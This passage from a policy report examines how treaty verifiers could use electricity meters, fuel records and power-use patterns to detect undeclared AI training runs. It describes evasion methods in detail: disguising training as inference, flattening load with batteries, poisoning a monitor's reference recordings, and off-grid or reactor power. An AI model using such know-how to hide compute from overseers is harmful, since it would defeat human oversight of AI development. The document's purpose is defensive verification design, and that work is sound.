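General multipliers are even less precise. Epoch AI estimates the power needs of all AI chips worldwide by multiplying their rated power by 2.5. For the model site, this would give 112 MW, and the extra 12 MW could power 7,700 undeclared chips. The multiplier is reasonable for a world total, but a verifier should measure the actual overhead at each site.

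At a site with a mixture of chips, an owner could replace some A100s with B200s that draw the same total power. The meter would show no change, but the B200s could do 2.9 times as much computing with 16-bit numbers as the A100s they replaced, and more with shorter numbers.

### What a meter error is worth in FLOP

With the conversion factor, we can also estimate how much computing a meter's error could hide. At a site of 1 GW, the size of the largest data centers now operating, an error of 0.2% is 2 MW. Over 90 days this is 4,320 MWh, or about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the model site's factor. The best class of meter in common use could therefore miss computing equal to four times the draft treaty's ban threshold. If the hidden chips were B200s using 8-bit numbers, the same error could hide 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

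At the combined error of 0.47% for a meter and its transformers, an operator could hide 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days at the 1 GW site, and 9 × 10²³, just under the ban threshold, at the 100 MW model site. Measuring for longer doesn't help if the meter always reads slightly low, because the unrecorded energy grows with the total.

A single Nvidia GB300 NVL72 rack, which holds 72 chips, draws about 120 kW according to *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026). With cooling, that is 144 kW, or 0.14% of the model site's consumption. If its chips are about as fast as B200s, the rack would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in roughly 90 days with 8-bit numbers at 40% utilisation. No revenue meter could reliably detect a load this small, but an inspector on site could see the rack.

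### Whether standard measures or regular updates would help

Part of the uncertainty comes from using manufacturers' published peak speeds instead of actual performance. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that peak operations per watt don't predict the energy a real inference workload needs, because most of that energy goes to moving data. It calls for standard benchmarks that include power. *MLPerf Power* (2024) describes one for machine-learning systems ranging from microwatts to megawatts. ITIF wants the US Department of Energy and the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop recommended ways to measure the energy AI systems use per unit of work, and it wants the US to promote them internationally.

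Such measures would give the verifier an independent figure for how much energy a known task should take on a known chip. ITIF's version would also let companies keep their models and training data private. Companies usually publish benchmark results to show how efficient they are, but under a treaty they would have an incentive to appear less efficient. A company that overstated the energy needed for its declared work could use the difference for undeclared work. The verifier should therefore run the benchmarks itself or use the most efficient result anyone has achieved on that chip.

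ITIF mentions tokens per joule, where a token is a short piece of text. This measure is useful for comparing inference systems but would be a poor basis for a limit in FLOP. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A conversion based on tokens would have drifted from FLOP by almost a factor of two in that time.

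Regular updates to the conversion factor would correct most of the drift caused by better hardware. At 40% a year, efficiency rises by about 9% a quarter, but the improvement comes in jumps when manufacturers release new chips. The H100, for example, uses 1.6 times as much energy per 16-bit operation as the B200. A technical body could measure each new chip before any site installs it, then publish separate factors for its number formats and main types of workload.

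Software also improves between chip releases. *MLPerf Power* reports a 32-fold increase in performance on a standard set of training tasks since 2018. According to Epoch AI, individual chips have become about 1.6 times faster each year, which would explain only a 17-fold increase in six years. Better software and larger systems presumably account for much of the rest. The technical body would have to retest old chips as well as new ones, because software that raises utilisation from 40% to 50% raises the conversion factor by a quarter on the same hardware.

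The most accurate calibration would use the site's own chips. The verifier could run a known workload on a random sample of them and measure the power at the distribution units, which would replace several general assumptions with measurements. Kimpson and colleagues' energy figures agreed to within 2–3% across several A100s of the same model. If the sample's efficiency differed from the site's average by 2%, the model site's 90-day total would still be off by 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

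## Separating AI work from other uses of power

The model site houses only AI servers, so a verifier can attribute its whole IT load to AI. Many real campuses also run ordinary cloud servers, whose load the verifier has to estimate and subtract from the revenue meter's total.

### What else uses power at a declared site

Ordinary servers run websites, databases and office software, so their load rises and falls with their customers' working day. Storage and networking equipment draw power more steadily. Cooling power depends on the weather as well as on the computers. If a heat wave raised the model site's PUE from 1.20 to 1.25, the site would draw 4.2 MW more without doing more computing. In mild weather, the same power could run about 2,700 undeclared H100s.

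The verifier can't measure this overhead once and subtract the same figure every month. In their work on hidden compute, Kimpson and colleagues treat overhead as a range, because the operator controls the fans, clock speeds and idle states. An operator who turned down the fans could use the saved power for hidden work without changing the total.

AI chips can also do scientific computing, such as physics simulations. Even a power meter on each rack doesn't separate this work from AI work, because the same chips may run a simulation and train a model on the same day.

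### AI's share of data-center electricity

*AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026) notes that most statistical systems don't measure AI data centers separately. Analysts therefore estimate AI's share from the hardware or the type of site. A common proxy is the electricity used by accelerated servers, which contain GPUs or similar chips. The IEA estimates that in 2024 these servers used 24% of server electricity and 15% of all data-center electricity.

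The IEA's figures for AI-focused sites give a higher share of data-centre electricity, 32% in 2025, and its growth rates imply about 25% for 2024. The 2024 share is therefore 15% counting only accelerated servers, or about 25% counting whole AI-focused sites. Most of the difference is probably overhead. If accelerated servers were assigned 24% of the electricity used by cooling and other equipment, matching their share of server electricity, their share of the total would rise from 15% to 24%.

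None of these figures measures AI work directly, since GPUs do other jobs and ordinary processors can run small models. They are also averages, so a verifier can't apply them to a particular campus, where AI's share of electricity use could be anything from zero to nearly 100%.

### How a small error grows at a mixed site

Suppose a cloud campus draws 100 MW, of which AI servers and their cooling use 10 MW. The verifier has only the revenue meter and the company's figure for the other load. If the company overstates that load by 5%, reporting 94.5 MW instead of 90 MW, the verifier's estimate of AI use falls to 5.5 MW. The missing 4.5 MW could run 2,900 H100s, which at 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers would perform 10²⁴ FLOP in ten days.

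The same 5% matters much less where AI dominates:

| True AI load at a 100 MW site | AI estimate if the company overstates the other load by 5% | Error in the AI estimate | H100s it could hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 5.5 MW | 45% | 2,900 |
| 50 MW | 47.5 MW | 5% | 1,600 |
| 90 MW | 89.5 MW | 0.6% | 320 |

A 5% error is easy to make or fake when the other load comes from thousands of servers whose use changes by the hour.

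### Keeping AI on its own circuits

The simplest remedy is to put the AI servers in their own hall, on separately metered circuits. With class 0.5 meters, the error at the 10 MW AI hall would be equivalent to about 30 H100s instead of 2,900. Inspectors would still have to look for AI chips in the other halls. Dense racks of these chips are easier to find, because a rack of 32 H100s draws about 42 kW, far more than most racks of ordinary servers.

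The draft treaty's rule against mixing would remove the need to subtract other uses of power at sites that comply, but owners of existing campuses might have to move thousands of machines. Separate circuits would give them most of the benefit at much lower cost.

Neither remedy covers scientific work on AI chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that the owner could move this work to ordinary processors, or do the task with a neural network so that the verifier can check it as AI. Otherwise, the two sides could agree on a way to check that program, perhaps by rerunning parts of it. The verifier could also classify the work as non-AI from its code, its data movements or the layout of the cluster. If the work isn't sensitive, inspectors could look at all of it.

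A weather service could probably accept full inspection, but a weapons laboratory would not. Moving the laboratory's simulations to ordinary processors may be the only option acceptable to both sides, even if the simulations run more slowly.

### What training looks like on a power meter

In each iteration of a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at nearly full power, then exchange results at close to idle power. The chips wait for each other, so the whole cluster's load rises and falls together. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements of such a run on H100 servers, with most of the fluctuation between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second.

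Inference uses power less regularly than training. Chips switch between reading a prompt, generating the reply, and waiting. Reading takes a lot of power, and generating takes less. According to *From Servers to Sites* (2026), a facility's demand depends on how these states change over time and overlap across many devices. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) reports that inference doesn't create the facility-wide fluctuations typical of training.

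The difference also affects how many servers an operator can fit on one power supply. A study of cloud clusters cited in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) found about 3% spare capacity during training, because all the servers peak at once, and about 21% during inference.

### How well the pattern identifies the work

Three studies from 2026 tested whether a verifier could use such patterns. Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* used sensors built into the chips, which report power, temperature, memory use and other readings. Gargiulo and Kulp's *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* measured current with a probe clamped around the power cables of a single H200. Kimpson, Baker and Graham's *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* simulated a meter for a whole facility.

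| Study | Readings per second | Data | Main result | Result against the hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1 | 1,404 runs on nine chip models | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 10 million | 930 five-second recordings, plus 680 of disguised training | 97% accuracy | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues | 20 | Simulated five-minute recordings | At least 96% of training detected, with 1% false alarms | 27% of five-minute periods, but 87% of runs within a day |

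Rahman and Tajdari included 185 runs of other work, such as physics simulations and video rendering. Their classifier mislabeled about 3% of non-training runs as training. At that rate, each check of the model site's 64,000 chips would produce about 2,000 false alarms if all the chips were doing permitted work. A worse problem is that the operator's own software reads the built-in sensors, so a suspect operator could replay old readings.

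Gargiulo and Kulp used an external probe to record the power draw of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads, and tested their classifier on models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in the chip's power during the optimizer update, the step that adjusts the model's weights. The dip occurs because memory speed limits this step.

The most effective disguise mixed inference with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which shortens the dip by training only a small set of added weights. An extra rule designed to detect the dip caught nearly all of this disguised work. The four disguises tested slowed training by 28% to 69%. Most of the useful signal was below 20,000 cycles per second, so a real system could use a much slower recorder, but it would still need a probe for every chip.

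A single facility meter would be far cheaper, but in simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, it had to take at least two readings a second to detect training, each averaged over no more than half a second. An hourly reading from a revenue meter averages over thousands of iterations, which removes the training rhythm completely. The researchers' detector uses a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research to follow this rhythm as it speeds up or slows down. It still found every run when training made up only 20% of the AI load, which is encouraging for mixed sites.

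They also simulated eight ways to hide training from the detector. Only one worked well, which was to make the amount of calculation vary extremely from one iteration to the next. The strongest version hid 73% of five-minute periods without slowing the chips. But when they trained a small model this way, it needed 93% more compute to learn as much. Over a full day, the detector still caught most of the simulated runs.

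These facility results need testing at real sites. The simulated training follows published measurements, but nobody has checked the inference model against real recordings. Some permitted work, such as inference in large batches, also has a regular rhythm. If a site is allowed to do some training, the pattern can confirm that training is happening but not whether the run is over the limit.

### Option C: matching the load to declared work

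Baker and colleagues' Option C avoids the general question of what training looks like. The company declares each workload, and the verifier works out what pattern of power use, and perhaps data traffic, it should produce. It then counts the chip-hours that match:

Chip-hours explained = chip-hours with the pattern expected from a verified workload

The company has to account for almost all of its chip-hours. If it accounts for 95% of the model site's 138 million chip-hours, the remaining 6.9 million could perform 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the draft treaty's ban threshold. To keep the unexplained compute below that threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, the company has to account for 99.5%.

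The verifier could find the expected power pattern by running the workload on similar chips of its own, or the company could calculate it. Public recordings such as *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), which covers fine-tuning and inference, could help test those calculations. *From Servers to Sites* describes a way to combine the power patterns of servers into a pattern for a whole facility. But a company might do the declared work in fewer chip-hours while preserving its power pattern, and use the saved time for other work. Baker and colleagues list this as an open problem.

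Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a method similar to Option C on one H200. He recorded the chip's current during permitted work (inference and idling), then looked for anything that differed. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds, without having been given examples of training. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but at that rate 64,000 chips would produce more than 7,000 false alarms an hour.

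The monitor's reliability depended on the recordings of permitted work. If Kimpson left idling out of them, the monitor sounded an alarm almost constantly while the chip was idle, so a verifier would notice the mistake. Secret training during the recordings was much more dangerous. The monitor used about 28 minutes of recordings to set its alarm threshold. Adding 90 seconds of training to them hid one of the disguised runs entirely, and no alarm revealed the problem. Testing the monitor with ordinary training wouldn't have revealed it either, because the monitor still detected ordinary training.

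The verifier therefore has to watch the recordings being made on more than one visit. Using a reference from a single day caused false alarms for 29% of the same inference work on other days. An alarm also shows only that the work was undeclared, since Kimpson's monitor reacted just as strongly to non-AI calculations as to training.

### Why a state could still disguise training

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expresses doubt that power use can identify the work a state is doing. A state might make training look like inference by slowing it by, say, 20%, which it could easily tolerate. Most of the disguises tested in 2026 had more overhead than that, but still not enough to stop a government. At the model site, a disguise that required 93% more compute would lengthen a run of 10²⁴ FLOP from 11 hours to 21.

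As a remedy, the report proposes giving inspectors temporary access to the code. They would review it while recording the chips' power use, and afterwards the verifier would need only the power readings. Inspectors would have to return whenever the software changed significantly. Since the code might be among a state's most closely guarded secrets, they might have to live on site with limited contact with their home country. It would also be hard for them to confirm that the chips were running the code they had been shown, and Kimpson's 90 seconds of hidden training show that a small deception would be enough to mislead them.

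The preferred method in the same report is a physical limit on the data connections between groups of about 128 chips. Each group could still answer users' text questions, but the groups couldn't exchange data fast enough to train a large model together efficiently. Inspectors could check the cables and network equipment without interpreting power readings. However, better methods of training over slow connections could make this limit less effective.

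### Equipment that protects the grid also hides the pattern

Even an honest company has good reason to flatten the load from training. The swings can reach tens or hundreds of megawatts, at frequencies that may damage turbines or destabilize long transmission lines. In an example from Choukse and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, a utility limits fluctuations at frequencies between 0.1 and 20 cycles per second. Kimpson and colleagues' detector searches between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second, entirely within that range.

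Operators can flatten the load by giving the chips extra calculations whenever their power draw drops. Choukse and colleagues built software that does this, which slowed training by less than 5%. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes a similar approach that the company already uses in its cloud.

Nvidia's GB200 chips can keep their power draw above a set minimum, which can be as high as 90% of their rated power. In a simulation based on a real training run, this increased energy use by 10.5%. The feature also wears out. Choukse and colleagues consider its expected life reasonable compared with a GPU's usual five years, but Oracle says such features last only one or two years.

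Storage wastes much less energy. A battery or similar device charges while the chips communicate and discharges while they calculate. Choukse and colleagues recommend putting storage in each rack and combining it with one of the other methods.

Energy storage is the most serious problem for a verifier. Kimpson and colleagues found that raising the chips' power between calculations didn't hide training from their simulated detector at any setting they tried. They didn't simulate storage, but they expect a large enough device could make the load look completely flat without slowing the training. Weaker smoothing may matter less, since removing half the swing near the training frequency barely affected detection. Removing 90% or more cut detection to between 45% and 63%.

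A flat load is therefore no sign of cheating, and the verifier can't reasonably ask a company to switch off equipment that protects the grid. The verifier could put a meter between the storage and the chips, or on the storage itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the storage is in the racks, though, the model site would need 2,000 meters instead of one or two at the substation.

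Smoothing software also gives a company an excuse for extra computing. The calculations that fill the gaps are usually useless, but Choukse and colleagues note that a real, low-priority job could fill them instead. If the filler calculations used as much extra energy as in the GB200 simulation, a company that replaced them with hidden work could do about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the model site in 90 days. The company should have to declare the smoothing software like any other workload and let the verifier check what it calculates.

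## Power generated on site or off the grid

A utility's records show a site's total consumption only if the utility supplies all of its power. Suppose the model site keeps drawing 100 MW from the grid and adds gas engines that produce another 50 MW. The revenue meter still records 72,000 MWh a month and passes every accuracy test, but the site can now run 32,000 more H100s. If the owner takes the site off the grid and runs it on engines, the utility records no consumption.

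Self-generation was zero in the model site's energy balance, but at many new AI sites it will be the largest term.

### How common self-generation has become

Few data centers ran on their own power around the clock before 2025. Cleanview, a market research company, tracks the US projects through permits, company filings and satellite images. In *Bypassing the Grid* (June 2026), its chief executive, Thomas, counted 59 data centers that planned about 90 GW of their own generating capacity. Only 2 GW was operating, three-quarters of it at xAI's sites. Operating capacity had nearly doubled by October, according to Thomas's *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* (2026). *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives a later Cleanview figure of 4.9 GW. At full power, that capacity would supply about a sixth of the 29 GW that US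 data centers use on average, if the estimate of 256 TWh a year is right.

Other counts differ because their scope differs. Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reports a worldwide count by the research firm BloombergNEF. Martos's *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double* uses data from the nonprofit Global Energy Monitor (2026), which counts any gas plant built mainly for data centers, even one outside the campus.

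| Count, 2026 | Coverage | Planned (GW) | Under construction (GW) | Operating (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, March | On-site gas, world | 114 | 7.5 | 2 |
| Thomas, June | Own generation, US | 90 | 1.1 | 2 |
| Martos, August | Gas plants for data centers, US | 189 | 16.9 | Not given |
| Newsroom America, November | On-site gas, US | 115 | 15.8 | 4.9 |

In June, Cleanview counted 1.1 GW of generators under construction, but 7.8 GW at campuses where any building work was under way, so the two figures probably aren't comparable. Many of the planned plants may never be built. Announcements and early plans made up 60% of the June total, and *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (Axios, 2026) describes local opposition and doubts about reliability.

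Almost 90% of the projects BloombergNEF identified are in the United States. But the firm worked from permits, news reports and company announcements, so it would tend to miss plants in countries that publish little.

Most of the equipment is smaller than what a utility would buy. Hausfather (2026), in *Off-grid data centers have 60-80% higher emissions*, cites Cleanview data in which plans call for simple-cycle gas turbines at about 46% of off-grid data centers and piston engines at about 34%. Some sites will use fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity without burning it. One Texas campus for OpenAI is to have 620 engines with a total capacity of 2.58 GW. Two other campuses, in West Virginia and Utah, are planned without any utility connection.

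### Why self-generation isn't suspicious in itself

Developers generate their own power mainly to save time. A grid connection can take seven years in northern Virginia and up to a decade elsewhere. Thomas estimates that an AI data center earns $10–12 million a year per megawatt. A private gas plant usually costs more than a grid connection, but it pays for itself if it lets the chips start running a year or two earlier.

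US policy also encourages developers to bring their own generation. In March 2026 President Trump was promoting a plan for data centers to power themselves, which he said would protect households' electricity rates. A 2025 Ohio law allows approval of private plants within 45 days, with no public notice or hearing. New Mexico exempted operators of private grids from its renewable energy requirements. Texas gave its grid operator the authority to disconnect loads above 75 MW during shortages, which Thomas thinks may have made private generation more attractive there.

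Koopmanschap and Barten worry that such policies could make off-grid power normal. They call hiding from power monitoring "relatively straightforward at any scale" because anyone can generate electricity off the grid. This is true if the search relies on utility records, but a 100 MW gas plant still needs a fuel supply and gives off hot exhaust, and outsiders have used such exhaust to check on xAI.

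### What flyovers showed at xAI's site in Memphis

xAI announced its first Memphis data center, Colossus 1, in June 2024 and soon began installing gas turbines. The fullest account is SELC's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*. SELC, the Southern Environmental Law Center, represents the civil rights group NAACP against the company, so its account is partisan, but the dates and photographs are specific.

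Residents were the first to notice the gas turbines at xAI's Memphis data center. In August 2024 the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC) asked the county health department for the site's permits, and the department found none. xAI applied in January 2025 to run 15 turbines. On April 9 SELC and a partner group photographed the site from the air and counted 35. The 35 turbines had a combined capacity of up to 421 MW, according to *xAI gets permits for 15 natural gas generators at Memphis data center* (De Chant, 2025).

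The mayor of Memphis then said that only 15 of the turbines were running. An ordinary photograph couldn't show whether a turbine was running, so SELC flew over again on April 24 with a thermal camera. The images showed heat from more than 30 turbines. If the mayor's 15 were the model in xAI's permit application, they could produce about 250 MW, up to 170 MW less than the turbines in the images. That difference would be enough to power about 110,000 H100s.

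In June the NAACP gave notice that it would sue. Imaging still showed 24 turbines on the site at the start of July, according to Ars Technica's *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines*. On July 2 the county issued a permit for 15 turbines, and SELC says xAI removed the others.

Much the same happened across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where turbines supply Colossus 2. The state regulator told xAI in July 2025 that it needed no permits because the turbines sat on trailers and would stay for less than a year. The first public sign that they were running was neighbors' complaints about the noise in November. Journalists later filmed them with a thermal drone for Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*. Mississippi approved 41 turbines in March 2026. The NAACP sued in April, saying xAI had installed at least 27 turbines, with a total capacity of at least 495 MW, without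 permits. A federal judge refused to dismiss the case on October 30 (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). She ruled that the turbines don't qualify for an exemption as mobile sources, but hasn't decided whether xAI broke the law.

The Memphis flights are encouraging for a verifier because a nonprofit with a hired camera disproved an official statement within days. But the data center's location was already public, and the United States lets private aircraft fly over such sites. The count of 35 also came ten months after the project began, long enough to complete many prohibited training runs. A thermal image shows that a turbine is hot, which is weak evidence of how many megawatts it produces.

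Large plants can also go unnoticed when nobody complains. In October 2026 Thomas said that the gas engines at Novva's West Jordan data center, one of the largest such plants operating in the country, had received almost no media attention.

### Following the fuel

A verifier who can't meter the electricity can extend the energy balance to the fuel. If the model site made its 100 MW from gas at 40% efficiency, it would need:

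100 MW ÷ 0.40 = 250 MW of heat

A site that burns gas containing 6,000 MWh of fuel energy a day, or 21,600 gigajoules, would use roughly 570,000 cubic metres daily, since a cubic metre provides about 38 megajoules. At about 56 kg of carbon dioxide per gigajoule, it would emit 1,200 tonnes a day.

Diesel generators with the same efficiency would burn about 600,000 litres a day, or 20 tanker loads of 30,000 litres, and emit 1,600 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Steady deliveries on that scale would be obvious to anyone watching the gate. But a run of 11 hours, enough for the model site to reach the draft treaty's ban threshold, would burn only 275,000 litres. Emergency tanks that hold a day's supply could cover that without a delivery, so inspectors should also record tank levels and the running hours of backup generators.

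Solar power has no fuel to measure, but it takes up a lot of land. In a sunny place, panels average about a quarter of their rated output, so the site would need some 400 MW of them, covering about 8 square kilometres. It would also need about 1,500 MWh of storage to run through a 15-hour night. Meta's planned battery installation in Bowling Green, Ohio, holds 678 MWh in 176 containers. The model site would need about 390 of those containers, and another 620 for each sunless day it had to run through.

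| Supply for 100 MW | Needed | Who else has a record | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 570,000 cubic metres a day | Pipeline operator | Generators, hot exhaust, pipeline work |
| Diesel | 600,000 litres a day | Fuel supplier | Tankers, tanks, hot exhaust |
| Solar and batteries | 8 square kilometres, 1,500 MWh of storage | Nobody | Panels and battery containers |

A fuel balance is much less precise than an electricity meter because the verifier has to know the generators' efficiency. If the fuel supplies 250 MW of heat, each percentage point of efficiency changes the electrical output by 2.5 MW, enough to run 1,600 H100s. If the verifier assumed 40% and the engines achieved 45%, the owner would have 12.5 MW more than the verifier calculated. A 1% error in the gas measurement adds another 1 MW.

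A site that generates its own power from piped gas still leaves fuel records with the pipeline operator. A company making a false declaration would need the operator's help to make those records match. But the state might own the pipeline, and a site using 570,000 cubic metres a day would account for about 0.02% of US gas consumption, which could easily go unnoticed in national statistics. Records of imported gas are more reliable because the exporting country keeps its own.

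Emissions permits can be used to estimate a plant's power output before it is built. Amazon plans an off-grid campus in West Texas with 35 turbines and a capacity of 7.65 GW. Thomas (2026), in *Scoop*, found a state permit that allows the plant to emit 33 million tons of carbon dioxide a year. At the model site's rate of emissions, this would correspond to an average output of about 6.8 GW, or 88% of the plant's capacity. The ultimate user wasn't obvious from the permit, though. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom* cites the plant as an example of how analysts have to piece together clues to link such projects to technology companies.

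Measuring pollution from a distance is less reliable. SELC cites a study based on NASA data that found nitrogen dioxide rose by 3% in Memphis after xAI arrived. A change that small is hard to separate from the effects of traffic and weather, and even harder to convert into megawatts. A site could also remove most of this signal without using less electricity by replacing its turbines with fuel cells, which emit about 92% less nitrogen oxide.

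### A state with a naval reactor

A military reactor defeats almost all of these checks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that the United States has at least 100 naval reactors, each with an output in the tens to low hundreds of megawatts. A cluster of 5,000 H100s needs only about 6 MW. The paper concludes that a state could probably, with some effort, set up hundreds of megawatts for a secret training run distributed over many sites.

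A 50 MW naval reactor could power half the model site, and that half would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 22 hours. The reactor would produce no utility bill and no carbon dioxide. Naval reactors can run for decades without refueling, so inspectors would have no regular fuel deliveries to count. IAEA inspectors couldn't help, because their agreements with the United States and China don't cover naval fuel. The state would also have a plausible reason for keeping foreign inspectors away from the naval base.

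A state could power a secret data center with naval reactors, but that doesn't mean it would. Most naval reactors are in use on ships, where much of their output turns the propellers rather than generating electricity. To supply a data center, the navy would need larger generators or a reactor on land, and crews who could keep the secret. A state that controls its utilities might find it easier to falsify the records of an ordinary power plant.

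Reactors are a much smaller problem at a declared data center, because inspectors need access only to the cable where it enters the building. At an undeclared one, the verifier has to find the chips or the heat by other means. The report recommends tracking chips from the factory, partly on the grounds that power is an unreliable way to find clusters of a few thousand chips.

Data centers in orbit would also draw no power from a utility, but they are still mostly plans. In November 2025, the startup Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one H100, well below the 16 that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored. A 100 MW station would need about a third of a square kilometre of solar panels, and other countries can track both launches and satellites, so secret computing is probably easier on the ground.

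### What to require of sites that make their own power

A treaty should require parties to declare every generator that can supply a declared site, including backup units and trailer-mounted ones. General Electric says it can install its 35 MW trailer-mounted turbine in 14 days. Such a unit could arrive, power 22,000 H100s for a month and leave between two quarterly declarations. The draft treaty's notice period for moving chips would also work for generators.

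Registering generators when they leave the factory would be far less informative than registering AI chips, as some proposals would do, because generators have many legitimate uses outside data centers. Concentrated supply would make registration easier, since five manufacturers supply 94% of the permitted or installed capacity that Thomas identified. But developers are also buying used turbines and converted aircraft engines, and SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reports a growing resale market as some projects fail.

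Installed capacity is only an upper limit on electricity use. An off-grid site needs spare generators in case one breaks down, so a campus with 120 MW of engines may never use more than 100 MW.

The best place to measure the electricity is at the generator terminals, where it leaves the machine. Meters there can be as accurate as a utility's, and one meter can cover several generators. The 620 engines in Texas form ten power blocks, so ten main meters could cover them if inspectors check the wiring inside each block. The verifier should also meter what the power plant itself uses, or the owner could claim that pumps and fans used some of the electricity that went to the computers.

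Some private plants involve a second company with its own interest in accurate electricity metering. Williams, a pipeline company, is building plants for Meta under a long-term service agreement, and VoltaGrid supplies engines for Oracle's campuses. If payment depends on the energy delivered, the suppliers' invoices could partly replace the missing utility bills. Where one company owns both the generators and the computers, the verifier has to install its own meters.

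Inspectors can then check the terminal meters against fuel records. Suppose the pipeline operator's figures show 250 MW of heat and the meters show 90 MW of electricity. That implies the generators are 36% efficient, but an earlier test of the same generators found 40%. They may be running badly, or another generator may be burning some of the gas. Inspectors can find out which by testing the generators again and tracing the gas pipes.

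Emissions monitors in the exhaust stacks would be useful mainly for detecting unrecorded fuel, such as gas from a second pipeline. Estimating electricity from their readings depends on generator efficiency, as it does with the fuel balance, and errors of several percent are common. A thermal camera pointed permanently at the stacks would be cheaper. It would show which generators ran and when, and the verifier could compare those hours with the readings from the terminal meters.

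## Looking for undeclared sites in electricity records

All the checks so far require the verifier to know where the site is. To find a hidden data center, the verifier has to search utilities' billing records for customers who use power the way a data center does. Whether this is realistic depends mainly on how large the hidden site would have to be, which depends on the limit the treaty sets.

### How much power a violation needs

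At the model site's conversion factor, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs an average of 0.5 MW over 90 days, and a run ten times as large needs ten times the power. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set different limits. Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban them above 10²⁵. *A Narrow Path* and a proposal by Aguirre would require a license above 10²⁵ and ban runs above 10²⁷.

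The table gives the average power over 90 days at 40% utilisation. The last column compares the H100 figure with the reporting thresholds that governments use or plan.

| Size of run (FLOP) | H100s needed | Power with H100s, 16-bit | Power with B200s, 8-bit | Against existing reporting thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 320 | 0.5 MW | 0.15 MW | Just below the lowest, the EU's |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 5 MW | 1.5 MW | Above the EU's and EIA's, below China's |
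| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 50 MW | 15 MW | About the level of the US large-load registry |
| 10²⁷ | 320,000 | 500 MW | 150 MW | Above all of them |

A party that wanted to stay hidden could also reduce its power draw by taking longer. Spread over a year, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs only 1.2 MW with H100s, or 0.4 MW with B200s.

With a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, a violation at a single site would be hard to miss. Pilz and Heim (2023) estimated in *Compute at Scale* that only 110 to 225 data centers worldwide exceeded 100 MW. If the limit were 10²⁴ FLOP, the verifier would have to find a smaller load than many hospitals draw.

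### Working through a utility's records

Suppose a government has agreed to search its own territory and the utilities cooperate. They could proceed like this:

1. List every customer above a certain average load whose use is steady day and night.
2. Cross off the declared data centers, and customers whose business explains their consumption.
3. Compare the electricity sent down each feeder (the line from a substation to a group of customers) with the customers' meters, as utilities do to catch theft.
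4. Inspect whatever is left.

Steady electricity use is a weak filter for finding data centers. Unlike most commercial buildings, data centers don't use much less power at night. But the owner of a hidden cluster could imitate an office by running the chips at half power for 12 hours every night. This would reduce the computing done each day by at most a quarter, so a 90-day run would take up to 120 days. It would be better to select customers by size and use steadiness only to decide whom to check first.

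Ruling out industrial customers also takes care. Scher and colleagues would consider sending inspectors to every aluminum smelter to make sure that nobody has turned one into a data center. Production figures could narrow the list. A smelter that draws 500 MW and uses 14 MWh per tonne, a typical figure, makes about 860 tonnes of aluminum a day. If its owner diverted 50 MW to chips, production would fall by 86 tonnes a day, and the shortfall would show up in its customers' orders. Diverting 5 MW would reduce production by only 1%, which aging equipment could just as easily cause.

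A criminal case in Lithuania involves an even smaller load. According to Lrytas' *Jonavos gyventojas kaltinamas bendrovės elektros energijos naudojimusi virtualiųjų valiutų gavybai* (2026), prosecutors accuse a power engineer at a factory of mining cryptocurrency in a side room of its urea workshop from January 2019 to February 2024. 15min's *Jonavietis darbdavio elektrą naudojo kriptovaliutoms kasti* puts the damage at more than €128,000. If the entire sum was for electricity at €0.10 per kWh, the machines drew about 30 kW on average. That could run roughly 20 H100s, slightly more than the draft treaty leaves unmonitored, and would hardly change a factory's total consumption.

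The feeder comparison works best low in the network. If a feeder delivers 10 MW and the customers' meters add up to 9 MW, 1 MW is missing. The wires should lose 0.5 MW, which leaves 0.5 MW unexplained, enough for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. At a substation that supplies 200 MW, the same load would be 0.25% of the total and could easily be mistaken for meter error. The comparison would also miss a company that pays for all its electricity through a meter but claims to run a cold-storage warehouse.

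Utilities can inspect many customers in a few months. The Hitavada's *MSEDCL detects over 28,000 power theft cases in 3 months* (2026) describes a campaign by the electricity distributor in the Indian state of Maharashtra. Software scored customers on more than 50 criteria, such as sudden drops in demand, and 190 squads inspected sites. The squads found 27,964 cases of theft, about 50 per squad each month.

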